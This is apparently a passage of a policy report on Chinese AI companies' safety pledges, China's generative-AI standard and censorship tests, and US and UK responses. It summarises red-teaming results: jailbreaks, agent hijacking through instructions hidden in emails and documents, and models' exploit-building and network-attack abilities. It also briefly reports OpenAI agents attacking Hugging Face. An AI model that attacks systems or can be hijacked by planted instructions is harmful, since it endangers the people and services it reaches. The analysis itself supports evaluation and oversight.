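In 2024 Sheehan suggested watching for a new Chinese institution devoted to frontier safety. CnAISDA appeared the next year. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called this a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI but expected the institution to face substantial challenges at home. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) then found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and the loss of human control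 in a roadmap for Chinese technical standards. Both developments support Sheehan's claim that the meaning of "AI safety" has widened. Neither shows that the older, political meaning has gone away, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (Colville, 2025) later argued that it still comes first.

### The same list of dangers

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, stated the convergence view most boldly in July 2025, when the headline of his newsletter included the words "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and its chief executive has since called for the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so Clark had no obvious motive to flatter China.

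Clark (2025) claims less in the text of *Import AI 422* than in its headline. He relies on one report of about 100 pages from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose researchers tested some 20 Chinese and Western models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. He found that these dangers overlap almost one-to-one with those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google study, and concluded that there is "some agreement" among Chinese and Western researchers about what to study. He also noticed that the Shanghai researchers had not tested whether models follow party doctrine, which many Chinese companies do test.

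The report is good evidence that some Chinese researchers take extreme risks seriously, because running so many tests takes far more effort than signing a pledge. But it is poor evidence about China as a whole, because the laboratory, though affiliated with the state, doesn't set policy and is not one of the 17 companies that signed in December 2024. Clark's remark about party doctrine suggests that the companies may have different priorities from the laboratory.

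### From company pledges to government talks

Singer has become more confident that both sides take the risks seriously, and less interested in the pledges. Just before Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, he wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) that serious concern about extreme risks was "no longer one-sided". He contrasted this with official talks in Geneva in 2024, where the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. His example of the change is the Shanghai laboratory's testing, and he cites Clark's opinion that its results resembled Anthropic's. Singer's and Clark's statements therefore rest partly on the same report and are not independent evidence.

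Singer's 2025 article focused on company promises, but this one does not discuss them. He now wants the American and Chinese governments to discuss how to test models for extreme risks, within strict limits on what each side reveals. He rejects any deal in which the United States would relax its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. That is sensible, because the prospect of getting advanced chips would be a strong incentive to make insincere promises.

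Sheehan (2026) expects even less from promises. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer out of self-interest. Sheehan thinks, as he did in 2024, that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, and he considers trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary". Talks can still give American officials confidence that their Chinese counterparts understand the dangers. An official may lie about testing for a risk, but one whose colleagues have never run such tests will have trouble discussing them in detail. Technical knowledge is difficult to fake, a bit like the hard degree in the hiring example, though Sheehan concedes that it does not guarantee action.

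Others have made the optimistic case more broadly. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, cites China's published risk framework among its evidence that the major powers are beginning to agree about catastrophic dangers. MIRI quotes Xi telling a Shanghai audience in July 2026 that countries must keep refining measures to prevent a loss of control over AI. CAICT had dropped the phrase "uncontrollable elements" from its pledge a year earlier, and Xi's speech makes it less likely that CAICT did so because Beijing had lost interest in the subject. But MIRI set out to collect encouraging statements, and nearly all of them come from officials and scientists, with none from a company that signed the December pledge.

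The amount of safety research is more informative than another speech because papers take some work to produce. A column in Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI's finding that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The figure does not show whether any company changed a model because of those papers.

In *China is scared of AI* (September 2026), Kyle Chan argues that AI safety experts too often assume that China shares their worries. He says Chinese companies and policymakers think rapid AI self-improvement is still a long way off, so they see little reason to slow down for it. He does see limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, especially in cybersecurity. The disagreement is partly about timing, since a Chinese official can accept that AI might one day escape human control and still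 see no need to delay this year's models.

That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China. He acknowledged that the slowdown would require China's cooperation. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering" in response, and that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. An official who accepted every danger on Clark's list could have responded the same way, because Amodei was asking China both to cooperate and to stay behind in AI.

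Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, holds this view. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she argued that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. She thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to releasing open models. Given how Beijing behaved during the COVID-19 pandemic, though, she expects it would close itself off and not share what had happened.

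## The view that "safety" in these pledges mainly means political control

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, answered Singer, Sheehan and Clark soon after the Shanghai conference of July 2025. He agrees that a consensus on catastrophic risk would be worth having and that scientists on both sides should keep talking. But he calls the December pledge an example of "imagined convergence", because he thinks Western readers have given their own meaning to a word that already has an official one in China. His argument has four steps:

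1. The companies promised *anquan*, an ambiguous word.
2. A Chinese standard for generative AI spells out what *anquan* requires, in its list of 31 risks headed by violations of "core socialist values".
3. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge helped to draft the standard. It had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so all 17 knew about it when they signed.
4. The standard is therefore probably a fair guide to what the pledge means by *anquan*, which is a party-led project that puts political security first.

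The count of ten is right. The standard itself, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), names 41 drafting organisations, including Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, iFlytek, MiniMax, 01.AI, China Mobile and 360, or companies in the same groups. China Telecom would be the eleventh if a sister company of the subsidiary that signed the pledge counts. Zhipu is not on the list, but it helped to draft *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), published by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The standard was developed from that document.

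Helping to draft a rule is only weak evidence of agreeing with it. A company that must follow the rule anyway has good reason to join the committee, if only to keep the requirements manageable.

### How a chatbot gets approved

A company can't legally offer a generative AI model to the Chinese public until it has registered the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. According to *Guided Intelligence*, a later report by China Media Project, the company's submission includes its rules for labelling and vetting training data, its test questions, and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. CAC staff reportedly also test the model themselves.

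The standard tells the company how to prepare:

- **Training data.** The company samples a source, such as a website, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not use the source. It samples again after collection and filters whatever it keeps. Assessors then check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must be clean.
- **Test questions.** The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, covering every language the service supports, and updates it at least monthly. Assessors put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.
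- **Refusals.** The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

A general chatbot is expected to answer some questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions, and has to teach it acceptable answers.

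Colville's account of the standard needs small corrections. He dates it to March 2025 and credits the CAC, but the market regulator and the standards administration issued it on 25 April. A vendor's catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025*, lists it as a "recommended" national standard, so it isn't formally mandatory, and the list of risks and the question bank are in appendices marked "for Reference". In practice, companies probably have little choice, because the standard supports registration, according to its introduction, and the 90% requirement in the main text depends on the list. CSET, which published the English translation, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and updating their models quickly.

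### The 31 risks

The standard sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk, which gives a rough idea of its priorities.

| Category | Risks | Minimum questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | 400 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition |
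| Other people's rights | 7 | 140 | Privacy, defamation, physical and mental health |
| Needs of sensitive services | 2 | 40 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

The minimums add up to 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the company can divide the other 870 as it likes. Discrimination has a slightly higher minimum than core socialist values. Only three of the eight risks under core socialist values are mainly about protecting the party and the state: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. The other five include promoting terrorism and ethnic hatred, which Western companies also try to stop their models from doing.

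But a test may not cover what its familiar heading suggests. Colville relies on sample questions that a body involved in drafting the standard helped write. The political questions treat campaigning for human rights as a possible threat to state power, and they place academic research and public art under terrorism and extremism. China Media Project found that the questions about physical and mental health mostly concern health disinformation, and that none test whether a model would give information that could help someone commit suicide. The only question about biological weapons concerns accusing a country, without evidence, of developing them.

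The approval process in 2024 also looks more political than the standard's minimums suggest. A *Wall Street Journal* report from that July, quoted in *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* on the linguistics blog Language Log, said that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse. About half of the refusal questions concerned political ideology and criticism of the party. This is better evidence for Colville than the order of the 31 risks, because it describes what regulators asked for in practice.

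### Three chatbots and a question about Uyghur culture

Colville also tested three chatbots by asking them, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-western China. The sample questions put Uyghur cultural preservation under "undermining national unity".

Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 recommended no programmes and gave stock statements about the government's work to preserve the cultures of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some but added government-sponsored initiatives and an account of official efforts in the region. When asked a sample question about Taiwan, Zhipu's model denied that the island had gone through any "democratization process".

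This is a very small test. Colville reports three models' answers to one question and a second answer from one of the models, with no repeated trials and no American model for comparison. He reached DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, an outside service, so the answer probably came from the model itself and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. That matters to foreign users, who can download the model without using the website.

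Larger studies support his finding. *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a *PNAS Nexus* study that tested four Chinese and five foreign models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models were more likely to refuse or to answer inaccurately. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) found that the effect extends to questions about other countries. When researchers asked about human rights or ethnic minorities in another country, some Chinese models often recited Beijing's official positions instead, sometimes without mentioning that country.

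But slanted answers can come from sources other than a company's safety policy. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, probably because of Chinese text in their training data. Colville asked his questions in English, so this probably doesn't fully explain his results.

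His test is good evidence that signatories release censored models. It can't show whether they also check those models for dangerous abilities, because he didn't ask about any.

### Does the pledge mean what the standard means?

An organisation can both censor a model and test whether it would help someone build a weapon. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done both kinds of work. It ran the extreme-risk tests that impressed Clark and helped draft TC260's 2024 document, which also lists 31 risks.

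CAICT, which wrote the pledge, also uses *anquan* broadly. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter of translations from Chinese, describes CAICT's July 2025 safety tests of 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated two of the models high-risk. In another test, CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes involved "sensitive categories", which they called a new type of content security risk. CAICT could easily have had both dangerous code and sensitive content in mind when it wrote the pledge.

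The pledge's wording doesn't favour a mainly political reading. Neither the China AI Industry Alliance's December text nor CnAISDA's July 2025 version mentions core socialist values, and a promise to encrypt customer data or stage mock break-ins would be an odd place to find politics. The standard applies to generative AI services for the public, mainly those that can shape opinion or mobilise people, while the pledge covers AI models in general, including those sold to factories and hospitals. CAICT is also not among the standard's 41 drafters.

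Colville's fourth step also assumes that the 17 companies mean the same thing by "safety". But in *_China_Chatbot_26*, an issue of his newsletter, he notes the "diverse ways" in which Chinese enterprises view AI safety. *Guided Intelligence* concedes that outsiders do not know the CAC's exact criteria and that companies almost certainly also run their own safety assessments.

His argument works much better against two of the promises, to red-team models and to set risk baselines. A company with a registered chatbot already has a bank of 2,000 test questions and a pass mark of 90%, which it could count towards the pledge without doing anything new. The promise would then not distinguish a careful company from a careless one, because the law had already made both do the work. A foreign official who learns that DeepSeek red-teams its models still doesn't know whether the testers asked about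 nerve agents or Tiananmen Square.

The standard's pass marks would also be of little use for nerve agents. A censor may be able to tolerate a forbidden political opinion in one answer out of ten, but if a model refuses 95% of requests for a weapon recipe, someone who asks in 20 different ways will get one answer on average. China Media Project reports that its researchers needed about five minutes to jailbreak DeepSeek on the company's website, while the UK's AI Security Institute found that some models, which it didn't name, took up to seven hours. So a company can test extensively for political content and still have weak safeguards against other kinds of misuse.

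### The clause about weapons

Colville doesn't discuss a part of the standard's history that poses a problem for his view. In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the risk of people using generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. These are nearly the same dangers that Clark found in the Shanghai laboratory's report.

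The final standard did not exist when the companies signed the pledge in December 2024. If we can infer what they meant by *anquan* from their knowledge of the drafting process, as Colville argues, then the 2024 document is the better guide. It covers both subversion and biological weapons, so his method leads to a mixed reading of the pledge, somewhat closer to Singer's than to his own.

The clause was weak, though. It appeared in the general provisions, among the safety work that companies should do on their own, while the political risks were tested with question banks and pass marks. The 2025 standard kept the political tests but dropped the clause, and it does not mention weapons, deception or self-replication. The drafters may have left these subjects to other documents, such as China's national AI Safety Governance Framework, or they may have thought the warning was too vague for a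 standard that assessors have to apply.

### What changed in 2026

Chinese regulators have since widened the official meaning of *anquan* by issuing new documents. The standard still listed its 31 risks when CSET finished translating it in late May 2026.

Earlier that month, TC260 released a set of ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft them, so three signatories have now endorsed a much broader idea of safety. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation, the guidelines call for people to keep control of AI systems and be able to step in at key stages. They also warn users against becoming emotionally dependent on AI. But TC260 describes them as a reference document based on principles, so they carry less force than a standard that companies use for registration.

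New rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, are much firmer. Hunton's *China's First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect* explains that providers must prevent their systems from encouraging self-harm or suicide and from using emotional manipulation to make users dependent. They must also submit a safety assessment when they launch a service. This partly answers the complaint that the sample questions did not cover suicide. The same rules require training data to align with core values, so regulators have added protection for users without giving up any political control.

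Enforcement also mixes political control with other safety concerns. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of 2025, finds that penalties across China mostly concern content and missing registrations. One example is a companion app whose characters produced vulgar material, which many foreign regulators would also dislike. The review also describes a TC260 emergency guide from September 2025 that lists both serious violations of core socialist values and large data leaks as incidents that companies may have to report immediately.

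Censorship shows no sign of easing. In July 2026 the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 to evaluate Xi Jinping and explain what happened on 4 June 1989, and the model avoided answering.

In an interview that ChinAI summarises, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped to draft the standard, said that Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming. Instead, they depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government in time. On her account, a company can't legally launch a chatbot without testing it on the political questions, but no comparable rule requires it to test for weapons.

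## How Western officials have responded to the companies and their pledges

When Chinese law doesn't require a company to test its models for weapons risks, a foreign government can rely on the company's promise to do so or test the models itself. British and South Korean ministers welcomed the promises in 2024. American officials have since restricted exports to one of the companies that made them, and have tested one of its models. They didn't mention the company's promises when explaining either step.

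### Ministers in Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said it was a world first for so many leading companies from so many places to agree to the same safety commitments. In the UK government's press release, he added that the commitments would "ensure" transparency and accountability, although they are voluntary. His technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, welcomed "better representation across the globe". Lee Jong Ho, South Korea's science minister, said that no country or company could make AI safe alone, and that he expected the companies to apply effective safety measures from a model's design to its use.

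None of the three mentioned Zhipu or China, but the officials who wrote the release did, noting that the list included companies from "the world's two biggest AI powers". Sunak's remark that the pledge set a precedent for global standards suggests why the hosts wanted a Chinese company to sign it, since a standard that leaves out China isn't global. A dangerous model also does the same damage whichever country it comes from.

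The hosts also wanted an achievement to announce at the summit, and the list looked better with Zhipu on it. Ministers risk little by praising a pledge on the day they announce it, so their praise is weak evidence that anyone had checked whether Zhipu would comply. The more careful remarks in the release came from scientists. Bengio said that regulation would obviously have to accompany the pledge. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said that the commitments needed support in action as well as in principle, and that different companies' risk thresholds should be compatible.

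### Zhipu joins the Entity List

On 15 January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations the government considers a danger to American security or foreign policy. It also listed nine other companies, most with Zhipu in their names. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the companies advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The department gave no examples. American suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything the export rules cover, and officials refuse applications by default.

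To list a company, the department needs "specific and articulable facts" that give it reasonable cause to believe the company has acted against American interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. It doesn't need to prove that the company has done military work. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. One department's objection can therefore keep Zhipu on the list, whatever the company promises.

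Zhipu replied on the Chinese messaging service WeChat that the decision had no factual basis. It said it already had all the core technology it needed and expected no substantial effect on its business, as Zhang (2025) reported in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*.

The department gave its reason without mentioning the Seoul Commitments, which Zhipu had signed eight months earlier, or the December 2024 Commitments, which it had signed three weeks earlier. No Western government appears to have commented publicly on the December pledge, and the public debate about it was among researchers such as Singer and Colville. Officials may have said more in private, and their silence isn't necessarily a judgement on the pledge, which the companies signed on Christmas Eve at an event that no foreign minister hosted.

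Neither pledge asks a company to turn down military work, so Zhipu could keep every promise it made and still do the research that the Commerce Department objects to. Signing the Seoul pledge didn't protect Zhipu from being listed, but the listing doesn't show that American officials thought the company was lying about safety.

Britain kept Zhipu on its public list of Seoul signatories after the American decision, and three weeks later it added MiniMax and 01.AI. Sunak's government had first welcomed Chinese companies into the pledge, and the Labour government that had since replaced it still wanted them included. The two countries' policies are compatible, since Britain was recording promises while the United States was restricting exports. But a Chinese company could reasonably conclude that the American decision mattered more.

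### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

Two months later, the new Trump administration added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that plays a large part in China's AI safety community, to the Entity List. BAAI hasn't signed either pledge, but it belongs to CnAISDA and often brings Chinese AI researchers together. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, gave somewhat more specific reasons than it had for Zhipu. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), it accused BAAI and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernisation. It said that "these entities" had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, but not which entity had developed which. The restrictions on BAAI also go further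 than those on Zhipu, because they cover some products made outside the United States.

The bureau listed 80 organisations from several countries that day, including BAAI. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the listings as a whole were meant to stop adversaries from using American technology to strengthen their militaries. BAAI criticised the decision and asked the bureau to reverse it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025). The institute called AI a shared resource for humanity, like electricity.

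That answer doesn't address the charge, since militaries use electricity too. But the listing does hinder safety work. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls it a stumbling block for exchanges between the two countries. The Entity List doesn't forbid an American scientist to discuss safety tests with BAAI, but nobody is quite sure when a technical conversation becomes a transfer of technology, so cautious people will avoid such discussions.

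### Testing the models instead

The Commerce Department also runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. In autumn 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best, according to the trade site GovConExec. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the DeepSeek models were also far easier to hijack and jailbreak, and repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

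CAISI concluded that the security flaws and censorship in DeepSeek's models "may pose risks" to developers, consumers and national security. Commerce Secretary Lutnick went further and said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Tests of one company's models can't show that about foreign AI in general. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* pointed out that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2.

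Critics have also questioned whether CAISI is neutral. In May 2026, it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and noted that an independent index showed a fairly constant gap. The eight-month figure is reasonably well supported. Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites estimates of about seven months, and DeepSeek itself admitted to a gap of three to six months. The claim that the gap is widening is more doubtful. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that Chinese developers were only about four months behind in some cases, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare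 knappar in*.

When an American official insists that Chinese models are eight months behind, the official also helps Zhipu argue that the Seoul Commitments don't apply to its models, since the commitments cover only the most advanced ones.

The assessment most relevant to the Seoul pledge is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), because Z.ai is Zhipu's new name. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Its hacking abilities were similar to those of an Anthropic model released four months earlier. The results on safety and security were mixed:

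| Danger | What CAISI did | How GLM-5.2 responded |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with hacking | Made 30 requests with a clear malicious or unauthorised purpose, then repeated them with public jailbreaks | Refused most, even with a jailbreak |
| Building exploits, or code that turns a software flaw into an attack | Set 10 tasks of up to 300 turns each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Asked questions from a private set, with and without jailbreaks | Answered more often than American models but less often than other Chinese ones |
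| Hijacking an AI agent through instructions hidden in its data | Tried 31 public attacks using emails, calendar events and documents | Resisted all of them |
| Hijacking with attacks designed for the model | Used an automated system to search for better attacks | Held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones |

A malicious user could get around the first result by asking the model to build an exploit without stating the malicious purpose. Zhipu had published no results for hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, so outsiders could not compare CAISI's findings with the company's own.

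Some of the results are mildly encouraging about Zhipu. Its GLM-5.2 answered fewer of the dangerous biology questions than the other Chinese models in the comparison, which came from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Neither of those companies has signed the Seoul Commitments. One would expect this result if the pledge attracted more careful companies, but three developers are far too few to show that it did. GLM-5.2 was also newer than the other models, and Zhipu may simply have used better training methods.

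The comparison with American models isn't quite even. In the safeguard tests, CAISI left the American companies' extra filters on but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without any. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 would use it that way, but CAISI acknowledges that a customer of Zhipu's online service might get different answers. It also warns that a user who downloads the model can remove its refusals, so a determined attacker could get at least as much out of it as the tests did.

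CAISI could test the model without Zhipu's permission because anyone could download it, including criminals. CAISI (2026) published its findings on 17 July, a month after the release, by which time nobody could withdraw the model. A company's promise to test before release would be more useful than a test afterwards, if foreign governments could trust it.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, before Moonshot had made the model's weights downloadable and four days before its deadline for doing so. K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 exploit-building tasks, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best models achieved it in about 20 of the 41 tasks.

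The institutes also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so a real company would be harder to break into. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes called the results preliminary because the way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run.

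Britain had helped organise the Seoul pledge so that companies would report on these dangers themselves. Two years later, its own testers were working with the Americans to measure them in a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot hadn't signed the pledge, so it hadn't promised to report anything, and the tests filled that gap.

### What Congress found

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party is more interested in who controls a Chinese model than in whether it is safe. HSToday's *Deepseek Exposed* summarises the committee's April 2025 report, in which the committee found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government considers a Chinese military company. The committee also found that DeepSeek slanted its answers to fit party propaganda, as Chinese law requires, and that its model appeared to run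 on restricted Nvidia chips. It thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's.

John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, called DeepSeek a weapon "designed to spy on Americans", which goes well beyond those findings. Nvidia responded that it had followed the government's export instructions exactly, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. The finding about data applies to DeepSeek's app. A company that runs the downloaded model on its own computers doesn't have to send DeepSeek any data.

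In November 2026, Moolenaar's committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese models. They questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that Chinese open-weight models were cheap, good and already widespread in the American economy, and that Beijing was using them to make other countries dependent on China. None of the five main findings concerns a safety pledge. The committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contracts and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

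They paid particular attention to Zhipu. An annex covers the company's connection to the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, which is more specific than the connection described in the Entity List notice. In the foreword, the chairmen cite an American developer's report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu and may have a motive to exaggerate, but the chairmen add that the government's standards institute called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released.

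As an example of actual harm, the chairmen cite attacks in South Korea, where hackers broke into several of the largest banks in the autumn of 2026, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Models that rarely refuse requests can also help defenders, and Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) mention a case of this in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, a proprietary American model refused to help with the defence, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 provided the help instead.

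Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the committees "a bit handwavy" about the specific risks of using Chinese models. The committees warn that ordinary tests may miss some problems, but Uren says this is probably true of any AI system. He notes that DoorDash already treats all its models' output as untrusted, and he thinks the bigger danger is that American companies lose the market to cheaper Chinese rivals.

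### A company that can't say no

When he announced the investigation, Moolenaar said Chinese AI companies are "beholden to Chinese law" and could hand American customers' data to their government if it asked, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. This is the best argument for giving the pledges little weight, and it holds even if everyone at Zhipu is honest.

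Suppose Zhipu's managers sincerely intend to hold back a model that is too good at hacking. They test it, find that it crosses their threshold and cancel the release. Then the Chinese military asks for a copy. The managers can't realistically refuse, and they may be unable to tell anyone about the request. A foreign government that correctly judged them sincere would still be wrong about where the model ended up. Under the Seoul text, companies should even share sensitive details with their home governments as appropriate, so Zhipu could pass on a good deal of information about the model while keeping its promise.

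Chinese developers that depend on the state for money and computing power also have a strong reason to agree to its requests, even without a legal order. The House Homeland Security Committee's foreword describes leading Chinese developers as making heavy losses while supported by state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned.

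This argument is very strong for espionage and military use, but weaker for the dangers the pledges were written to address. Beijing has no obvious reason to order Zhipu to help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and many reasons to want the company to refuse. A company that can't refuse its government can still guard against misuse by criminals, and foreign governments would like to know whether it does.

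If officials dismiss a company's promises because it answers to Beijing, and dismiss its good test results because the tests might have missed something, the company can do nothing to reassure them. Some American officials might accept this, but they would then have to admit that the company's conduct on safety can't affect their policy. A company that noticed this would have one less reason to behave well.

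### What a signature earns

MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), published a day after the listing took effect, predicted that it would damage international cooperation. Signaling theory suggests how. A careful company in the earlier example would accept $5 million in testing costs to win $50 million in foreign sales. If Washington restricts the company anyway and its expected sales fall to $4 million, the company will no longer agree to the tests. Careful companies then behave like careless ones, and foreign governments can't tell them apart.

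Later events only partly fit the theory. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul Commitments after Zhipu was put on the Entity List, though they may have decided to join before then, and no other Chinese company had followed them by June 2026. The listing also did less commercial damage than the theory assumes, because it limits what Zhipu can buy from America, not what it can sell elsewhere. According to CAISI, Zhipu's revenue doubled again in 2025, to $105 million. The company went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by July its market value had risen from $7 billion to about $65 billion. Zhipu seems to have been right that the listing wouldn't hurt its business much, though nobody can know which models it would have trained with better access to American chips.

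Customers may matter more than export officials. Cursor told the congressional committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor had built one of its own models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot couldn't remove that risk by signing a safety pledge, because the risk comes from where the company is based.

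Chinese companies want to get off the American lists. People Graylin met at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 asked for this more often than for anything else, and several argued that restrictions on computing power leave laboratories with less of it for safety testing. That argument is partly self-serving. A laboratory with more chips could use all of them to train a bigger model. Asking a model 30 questions about hacking, as CAISI did, takes very little computing power, though extensive tests of AI agents take more.

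Graylin also reports the sceptics' reply that delisting a company gives it real capability in return for goodwill. He would still try conditionally delisting a few non-sensitive companies, since the government could reverse the decision. If the United States offered delisting in return for signatures, every company that wanted American chips would sign, and foreign governments would learn even less from the pledges than they do now. Offering it in return for letting outsiders test models before release would be better, because a careless company would have more to fear from the tests. Testing still wouldn't address the charge of military research that put Zhipu and BAAI on the list.

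Huawei was already on the Entity List when it signed the December pledge. According to Graylin, the company has accepted that it will stay there permanently, and his contacts left Huawei out of their requests. Huawei therefore probably didn't sign in the hope of getting its American suppliers back.

### The talks of 2026

Company pledges seem to have played no part in the US–China talks of 2026. Even Singer, who had welcomed the pledges in 2025, left them out of his proposals for Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing in May. Paul Triolo, one of the contributors to Graylin and colleagues' report from Shanghai, expected the two sides to discuss real guardrails for frontier models for the first time at their September meeting.

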